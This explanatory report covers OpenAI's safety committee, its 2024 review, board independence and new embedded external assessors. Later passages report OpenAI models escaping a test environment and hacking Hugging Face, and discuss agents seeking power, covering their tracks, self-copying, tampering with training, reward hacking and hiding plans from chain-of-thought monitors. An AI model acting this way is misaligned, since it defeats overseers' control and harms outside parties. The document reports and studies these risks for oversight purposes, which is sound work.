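# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, integrity hotline and 90-day review: the governance changes that followed the 2024 safety departures

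## What happened at OpenAI before the committee was formed?

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board oversees safety and security at the company, which makes ChatGPT. The board created it on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after the leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety research resigned. In September 2024 it became an independent board committee with the power to delay model releases. OpenAI has also pointed to an integrity hotline that lets staff report concerns anonymously. The main question about these measures is whether they gave anyone real authority over launches or mostly served to answer criticism, which had built up over about a year and concerned more than one issue.

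### A company under a nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system as smart as any person, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI restructured to raise capital while keeping the nonprofit's board in charge. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Most directors were independent, and no independent director held equity in the company.

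By 2023 this board was overseeing a very large business, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion that year. Some of what is known about the board's position comes from the spring 2026 trial of a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several former insiders testified, including Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018. She said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The structure's weakness was that it depended on executives to keep the board informed.

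### The Superalignment team and its computing pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new research team. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that standard training methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour, and that people will not be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI wrote that it had no way to control such a system and that the result could be human extinction. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

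The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. This work needs specialised chips that every other team at an AI company also wants, so in the announcement OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

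That wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI set no yearly schedule. It also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not specifically to the new team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

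### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The directors who remained were Sutskever, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo (head of the question-and-answer site Quora) and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They gave little explanation beyond saying that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

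Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his post as board chairman and quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and then moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). According to Bret Taylor, who soon became the board's chair, over 95% of employees asked for Altman's return (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI decided to rehire Altman on 21 November, four days after dismissing him. Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal, left the board, as did Toner and McCauley. D'Angelo stayed on, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

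The directors had formal authority over the chief executive, meaning the right to decide, and nobody seriously disputed this. But they lacked real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, because the staff would not accept their decision. Murati later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Toner explained the directors' decision in May 2024, in an interview that Fortune (2024) reported. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes "outright lying". She said the directors learned on Twitter of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch. Her allegation most relevant to this report is that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. If so, the directors could hardly have known whether those processes worked.

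Other insiders back up parts of this. Sutskever sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors and kept it from the full board, which included Altman, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication to directors. Her testimony deserves somewhat less weight because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Murati's testimony is harder to discount. She wanted Altman to stay as chief executive but testified that he told different people opposite things and at times deceived her, according to a Khaleej Times report, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

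Altman told the same court "I was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of misunderstandings, as ABC7 News reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors of 2023 were getting accurate information about safety.

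### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine Altman's dismissal. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work, as OpenAI's *Sam Altman returns as CEO* (2023) set out. Both had joined the board as part of the settlement that reinstated Altman, so they were not neutral about whether reinstating him had been wise. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings but kept the report private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

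According to OpenAI's summary, *Review completed*, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it removed Altman and had described its reasons accurately in public. It also found that the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security or the pace of development.

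OpenAI has relied on that last finding, and Taylor cited the review again in his reply to Toner. But the finding is compatible with Toner's account. She claimed that the board could not trust what it was told, including about safety checks, and a board in that position might never learn that a product was dangerous. She did not claim that the board had found a dangerous product.

When the review ended, Altman rejoined the board, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined as new directors. OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. The only committee it named was one for mission and strategy.

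### The testing of GPT-4o

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests models for severe risks and decides on safeguards. Under that version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower. OpenAI also publishes system cards, reports on a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

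The first big occasion to use the framework was GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, which OpenAI's leaders had scheduled for launch in May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal, testers completed the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from employees. The Post relied on three people who asked for anonymity. One said that "we basically failed at the process" and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch.

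A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week had been enough. He also described preparations that the critics had left out. In April he and the company's leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards before a release, that it would have little time to study the results. The team still concluded, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

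There is no sign that GPT-4o was dangerous in the ways the framework covers. Even the unhappy employees expected it to pass. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated it low in three of the four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. The complaint is that the launch date was set first and the evidence had to fit it. Outsiders could not check the results at launch, because OpenAI did not publish the card until 8 August, nearly three months later. Outside testers were still working in late June, but this was probably less serious than it looks, because OpenAI had held back some of the multimedia features and the last round of outside testing used the new voice mode.

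The Post's account of who prepared and approved the launch mentions executives, testers and the Safety Advisory Group, but describes no role for the board.

### The departures

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure the day after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". Leike was openly critical when he resigned. In a series of posts on 17 May, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities until they reached a breaking point. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his posts and that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. The company moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. A spokesperson said this would help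 OpenAI reach its superalignment goals, according to Fung (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt*.

Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got a far smaller allocation through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% at first and nearly all of the rest in the final year.

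Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal deprived the team of Sutskever's influence. One source disagreed and said the problem had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In July, five US senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published. NDTV reported OpenAI's reply that it was upholding its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. OpenAI added that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than by one team.

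Who is right depends on which promise is meant. Read literally, the pledge runs until July 2027 and names no team, so the May 2024 reports cannot show that OpenAI broke it. But the company had announced the pledge for "superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than "safety-related research". It is also hard to see how OpenAI was pursuing its chief research bet on the problem while refusing that team's requests for chips.

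At least six other safety researchers had left in the months before. One, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. But Fortune (2024) noted that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, thought the talk of an AI threat to humanity was overblown. Their objection is relevant to how much the Superalignment team's work was worth, but not to whether the company kept its word. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) reported that Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, on 28 May, the day OpenAI announced its new committee.

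### The exit contracts

Few of the people who left explained why in public, and on 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on one reason for their silence. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

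Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post. Gizmodo reported that within days Vox obtained company documents in which Altman and other senior executives had signed off on terms of this kind. Altman may have signed without reading them, so the documents don't prove that he knew about the clause, but they do show that the threat went out under the leadership's signatures.

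OpenAI then dropped most of these restrictions. It told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had or had not signed, and it released former employees from their non-disparagement terms unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. It repeated this to the senators in the summer. The senators had also asked about tender offers, the company-run sales in which employees of a private firm can sell their shares for cash. A former employee who keeps the shares but cannot join a sale is still under some pressure to stay quiet. OpenAI's reply about tender offers only restated that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

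The contracts also affect how much readers can trust the rest of this history. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their equity, and the Post's sources feared retaliation. Much of what is known about the spring of 2024 therefore comes from people outsiders cannot identify or question.

### The complaints

By the end of May 2024 OpenAI was facing four separate complaints, and a remedy for one would not necessarily do anything for the others:

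- Resources. The team working on the control of superintelligent systems did not get the computing power it expected. Fixing this takes some say over the company's budget.
- Rushed testing. Executives fixed a launch date and the safety tests had to fit it. Here somebody must be able to move the date.
- Silenced staff. People who knew about problems risked a great deal of money by speaking. They need protection, and someone to tell who can act.
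- Weak board oversight. Directors could not rely on what executives told them, and when they used their strongest power they could not make it stick. A new committee of the same board needs its own sources of information, and executives who will accept its decisions.

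## Who has sat on the committee, and how independent are they?

### The committee of May 2024

The first version of the committee had nine members, and six of them worked for OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The other five ran the company's technical and security work: Aleksander Madry (preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki, the new chief scientist. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June when he became a director.

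OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts and named two, neither of them a committee member: Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency who already advised the company, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official.

The committee could only make recommendations. It had 90 days to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safety processes before reporting to the full board. OpenAI would later publish an update on the recommendations it adopted.

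Critics objected that the company was overseeing itself. Roth raised this in the headline of *OpenAI has a new safety team*, which described Altman as running the team. Fortune noted that his role could draw scrutiny after Leike's criticisms. Taylor chaired the committee, so the headline overstated Altman's position, but the objection doesn't depend on who held the chair. As chief executive, Altman was responsible for the launches the committee would look at. He would help write its recommendations and also sat on the full board that would receive them. The five company heads on the committee would be judging processes they ran themselves, alongside Altman, their boss.

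OpenAI did not address this in its announcement. It presented the committee as a response to technical progress, saying that it had begun training its next frontier model and welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment". Putting insiders on a 90-day review is reasonable on practical grounds, because the people who run the tests probably know best where the tests are weak. It is much less clear why the chief executive had to be a member when the committee could have questioned him instead.

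Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, saw the committee as a sign that OpenAI was becoming an ordinary commercial company. He said in a report by Bajwa and Sriram that the committee should "help streamline product development while maintaining accountability". He seems to have meant this as praise, but Leike had complained that product development was running ahead of safety.

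### The change of September 2024

OpenAI changed the committee on 16 September 2024, when it published the results of the 90-day review. Altman and Taylor left, and the new list of members included no OpenAI employees. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. The committee also gained the authority to delay a release.

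Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that Altman's removal was apparently meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI did not give a reason, but its *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee "will become an independent Board oversight committee". The May announcement had not used the word "independent". The nonprofit's tax filing for 2024 obscures this change by saying that OpenAI formed "the independent Safety and Security Committee" in May 2024, when two-thirds of the members were on the company's staff.

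Three of the new committee's four members had served on the old one, so they had taken part in the review that recommended the new arrangement. Altman also kept his seat on the full board, which OpenAI said would oversee launches along with the committee.

### The membership up to December 2026

The same four people seem to have made up the committee for the next two years. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the committee. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission).

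Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) still listed Kolter as chair in June 2026, with D'Angelo and Nakasone as members. Its profile of Seligman does not mention the committee, but the publication wrote the article with AI assistance, so the omission may mean nothing. Seligman was still a director in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, published an audit of OpenAI's governance. She probably remains on the committee, but this is unconfirmed.

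Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026. No later change is publicly known as of early December.

| Member | On the committee since | Position on the company's board | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | September 2024 | Non-voting observer | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Director | Chief executive of Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook |
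| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 (current membership unconfirmed) | Director | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director | Former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Non-voting observer | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, government adviser |

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

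In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

His argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have systems capable of this within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement produces more and better automated researchers. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language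 models. He believes this would lead to superintelligence.

The other half of the argument is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate an agent to undermine human control, seek power and cover its tracks. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. He did not name the incidents, but in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

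In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He called these numbers subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and said he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

Christiano said his decision to join was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was asking people not to trust OpenAI more because its safety committee included someone well known for worrying about AI, though OpenAI could present his membership that way. But he said he was encouraged by how seriously the other members, the board and OpenAI leadership were taking these issues.

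Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to the Foundation's announcement, "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his CAISI title, so the recusals seem to cover his government work and not his work on the committee. They should stop him from judging OpenAI or its competitors on the government's behalf, though CAISI loses an experienced evaluator for some of its most important work. The Foundation did not mention any limits on his committee work, such as recusal from decisions that involve CAISI.

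### Employment, pay and outside business

None of the committee's members now works for OpenAI, so it passes the easiest test of independence. Christiano worked there until 2021, but that is a weaker tie than the six employees on the committee in May 2024 had.

Pay is harder to assess. ProPublica's figures from the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing list no pay for directors from the nonprofit itself, but a second column gives $140,000 for D'Angelo, $127,500 for Seligman, $99,030 for Nakasone and $53,494 for Kolter. That column normally covers pay from related organisations, so the money probably came from the business that the committee oversees. Company directors usually draw fees from the company they supervise, which makes this less of a concern. Taylor and another director, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, also received $140,000, so there is no sign of a bonus for committee work. The figures predate the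 restructuring and do not show what directors have received since, in money or in shares.

Equity raises a similar problem. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) introduced a long critical report by two watchdog groups. According to a summary of that report on chachara.club, OpenAI defined independent directors as those who hold no OpenAI equity. A director could meet this definition while owning a large part of a company that depends on business with OpenAI. Under the 2025 restructuring, the company's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the standard it uses. Former employees are among OpenAI's shareholders, and neither Christiano nor the Foundation said whether he still has a stake from his years at OpenAI.

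Not For Private Gain counted six directors out of ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is the only committee member among them. His company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. Such a customer generally wants better models soon, so a long delay to a release could hurt Quora. But D'Angelo voted in 2023 to dismiss Altman, which suggests he is willing to act against OpenAI's leadership.

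The coalition did not list any such ties for Kolter, Nakasone or Seligman. Since it was looking for conflicts, this is mild evidence that they have no large ones. The details of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, which the company said it had strengthened in March 2024, would be better evidence, but OpenAI has not published them.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) has also taken an interest in conflicts of interest at OpenAI, though not those of the Safety and Security Committee. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House committee said it was investigating whether nonprofits' investments inflate the value of companies in which executives or board members hold an interest. Because that investigation concerns charitable money, its findings would not reveal much about who can judge a model launch impartially.

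### Ties to the company's board

D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company whose safety practices they oversee. When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except Kolter joined that board. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives "to avoid fragmented governance" as one reason for the overlap. This has some merit, because directors who attend the company's board meetings should hear about products and plans earlier.

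The drawback is that the same people have to act in two roles. On the Foundation's board, their duty is to the mission. On the company's board, they must also consider shareholders, although its charter requires them to set aside shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters. A director who has just approved a sales plan at one meeting may find it hard to delay the product at the next. Not For Private Gain has asked how directors handle this and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, but neither answer is public.

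Christiano's appointment reduces the overlap a little. Like Kolter, he votes only on the Foundation's board, so OpenAI appears to have met its promise to have a second such director within a year of restructuring. But two months earlier the Foundation had added two directors who serve on both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted their arrival as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. Neither man is known to sit on the committee, but their arrival means that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also vote on the company's board.

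The committee belongs to the board of the Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. On paper, this puts the nonprofit in charge, and investors have no vote on who joins the committee. But in its account of its structure, OpenAI does not explain how the Foundation chooses its own directors, or what it would take to remove someone from the committee. The board can change the committee's membership, and it replaced most of the members less than four months after creating the committee. Altman still sits on that board. It is unknown whether a majority could remove a member who kept blocking launches. The answer may be in the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release.

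### Expertise and staff

OpenAI gave up some expertise when it made the committee more independent. The May 2024 version included the people who ran OpenAI's safety testing, alignment research and security. From September 2024, Kolter was the only AI researcher among the members. Nakasone knows cybersecurity well, which has become more important as models have become good at hacking, and D'Angelo has run large engineering teams. Seligman's experience is in law and crisis management. Christiano gives the committee a second member who can examine the technical evidence on alignment for himself.

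The members still need a source for that evidence. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations and that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee could therefore end up depending on executives for information, as the old board did. Expert members can ask better questions, but only if they have enough time. Grantable's 2024 tax data lists five hours for each director, which on this form means average hours per week. Because the number is the same for every director, it looks like a rough estimate, though it is consistent with a part-time role.

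The committee could make up for much of this with its own staff, but there is no public evidence that it has any. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The hires it has announced work on grants, finance and operations, and as of September it had no chief executive. Taylor testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The company has to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, so the company may have lent the committee some employees without announcing it. Those employees' careers would still depend on the company the committee oversees.

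## What did the 90-day review recommend, and what was done?

### The five recommendations

OpenAI published the outcome of the review on 16 September 2024, 111 days after it created the committee. It released its own summary of five recommendations. The full board had reviewed them, and OpenAI said it was adopting them. OpenAI had promised only a summary in May, and it did not release the review itself, so outsiders can't tell what weaknesses the committee found or whether the board rejected any of its advice.

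The wording matters, because some of the verbs that OpenAI used commit it to much less than others:

1. Independent governance. The committee "will become" independent, with the authority to delay a release.
2. Security. "We are pursuing" tighter internal segmentation of information, more staff for round-the-clock security operations, and continued investment in protecting research and products. OpenAI was also "carefully evaluating" a centre where AI companies would share information about threats.
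3. Transparency. "We will look for more ways to share and explain our safety work."
4. Outside testing. OpenAI "will explore more opportunities for independent testing" and "will lead the push for industry-wide safety standards".
5. Unified safety work. OpenAI would build one safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. To start on this, it had already "reorganized research, safety, and policy teams".

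Outsiders can check only a few of these commitments, such as whether the committee became independent of the company's staff and whether it approved a framework. Promises to evaluate, explore or look for things are statements of intent, which OpenAI could keep without changing anything. The security measures fall in between, because segmentation and night staffing are real changes but OpenAI gave no starting point, target or date for them.

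The list also leaves out much of what people had complained about that spring. It includes nothing on computing power for safety research or protection for staff who raise concerns, and it sets no minimum time for testing a model. OpenAI had already dropped the worst of its exit terms by then, which may explain the lack of staff protections. The power to delay a release and the promised launch criteria are relevant to rushed testing, and they are the most consequential items on the list.

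### Security

Segmentation limits employees to the code, data and plans they need for their own work, which reduces what a dishonest employee, or an attacker using an employee's account, can steal. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could know about sensitive algorithms and new products, a policy it called "information tenting". The paper also reported that the company had moved some technology onto offline computers and hired more cybersecurity staff. OpenAI therefore seems to have done a good part of what it said it was pursuing. The extra hiring fits the plan for round-the-clock operations but doesn't show that OpenAI now has full cover at night.

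It is less clear whether these measures were enough. In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to nation-state hackers, according to a headline that ran beside EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Keeping out a determined government is among the hardest tests in security, and OpenAI's closest rival did no better, so the report is better evidence of weak security across the industry than of whether OpenAI followed its own plan.

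The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is more awkward for OpenAI. The 2024 measures were mainly meant to keep intruders out and limit what insiders could take, but the attackers in this incident were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it would adapt its security "as the threat model and the risk profiles of our models change", but its containment had not kept up with the threat its models posed by the summer of 2026.

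The most novel recommendation was the centre for sharing threat information. Several US industries, including banking, have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Members report attacks and weaknesses to the centre, which warns the other members. This would be useful to AI companies because they hold similar secrets and probably face many of the same attackers. But they are also rivals, and a company that reports a break-in is admitting a weakness to its competitors.

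In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, took up the idea in another form, announcing that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. That July, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended an ISAC for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. The Forum's agreement serves much of the purpose OpenAI described, at least among the largest developers. Smaller companies outside the Forum don't benefit in the same way, though they may need the warnings more because they have fewer security staff.

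### Transparency

The third recommendation contained very few commitments and mostly described OpenAI's existing practices, citing the system cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of the company's first reasoning model.

OpenAI has continued to publish system cards for its major models, though it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one. The card for o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models released the same month, was the first OpenAI issued under the second version of its Preparedness Framework. By 2026 the company was publishing cards even for interim updates. The card for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 came out at launch, unlike the one for GPT-4o.

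According to the August card, OpenAI measured everyday safety, such as how the models handle disallowed content and mental health, at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way. It measured dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find the upper limit of what the models can do. This explanation is useful because readers who didn't know about the settings could easily misread the results. The card also included tests designed for users under 18, which OpenAI had not published before.

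The cards are much vaguer on other subjects, such as training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the research centre's December 2025 assessment, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires that data. In the o3 card, OpenAI says only that the data includes public information, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. This would not help an outsider work out whether, for example, a model had learned from dangerous biological research. OpenAI may have commercial and legal reasons for not disclosing more.

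### Outside testing before 2026

Much of the fourth recommendation described work already under way. OpenAI was "already developing" collaborations with outside safety organisations. It was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on how scientists can use AI safely in biological research. It had also "recently reached agreements" with the UK AI Safety Institute and its US counterpart, which has since become CAISI, which Christiano advises. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported Altman's announcement in the summer of 2024 that the US institute would get early access to the company's next frontier model. OpenAI published the recommendations after that, so they should not get credit for these agreements.

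OpenAI regularly used outside testers over the next two years. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that the organisation, which tests AI systems for deception, examined o1 before its public release and published its own paper with extra results. For o3, OpenAI used government institutes and three private groups: Apollo, Pattern Labs and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. These testers had access to early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates, according to what appear to be OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, in which Apollo also compared the model with pre-release checkpoints.

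So OpenAI did more than "explore" outside testing. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also argued that outside assessments help validate safety claims and "protect against blind spots".

The promise to lead on industry standards is harder to judge. In 2026 OpenAI published guidance on evaluating models that act as agents, noting that an agent's performance depends partly on its "harness", the tools, memory and limits it works with. The same model can look harmless in one harness and dangerous in another, so OpenAI wanted evaluators to state exactly what claim their setup was meant to test. The advice is sensible, but publishing it falls short of leading a push for standards, and OpenAI was soon in a dispute over what outside evaluators should be allowed to see.

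### The promise of employee-like access

Outside testers had mostly examined models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that this was no longer good enough, for several reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before its public release. A misaligned model could set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

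Apollo's main example was the Hugging Face incident. Apollo wrote that testing a finished model could not have caught it because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposed that evaluators work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo wanted to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument about timing is still sound, because a test before release can't prevent harm that has already happened.

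Altman had already made a very similar promise on 12 September 2026, when he pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. He made the pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had said it would set up such a programme.

### The embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements on 16 November 2026. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who gets working access inside OpenAI, under an agreement on scope and publication. OpenAI chose four organisations with different jobs:

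- Apollo Research is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two public reports.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success.) OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will test the monitors.
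- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire is to analyse the internal workings of models in order to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

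The first three are checking OpenAI's work. Goodfire's role is closer to helping with it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that it looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company OpenAI reportedly tried to buy is not the most natural choice to inspect it.

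Apollo has the most ambitious task, which is to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The last claim matters because OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This monitoring is much less useful if a model can plan sabotage without writing the plan down.

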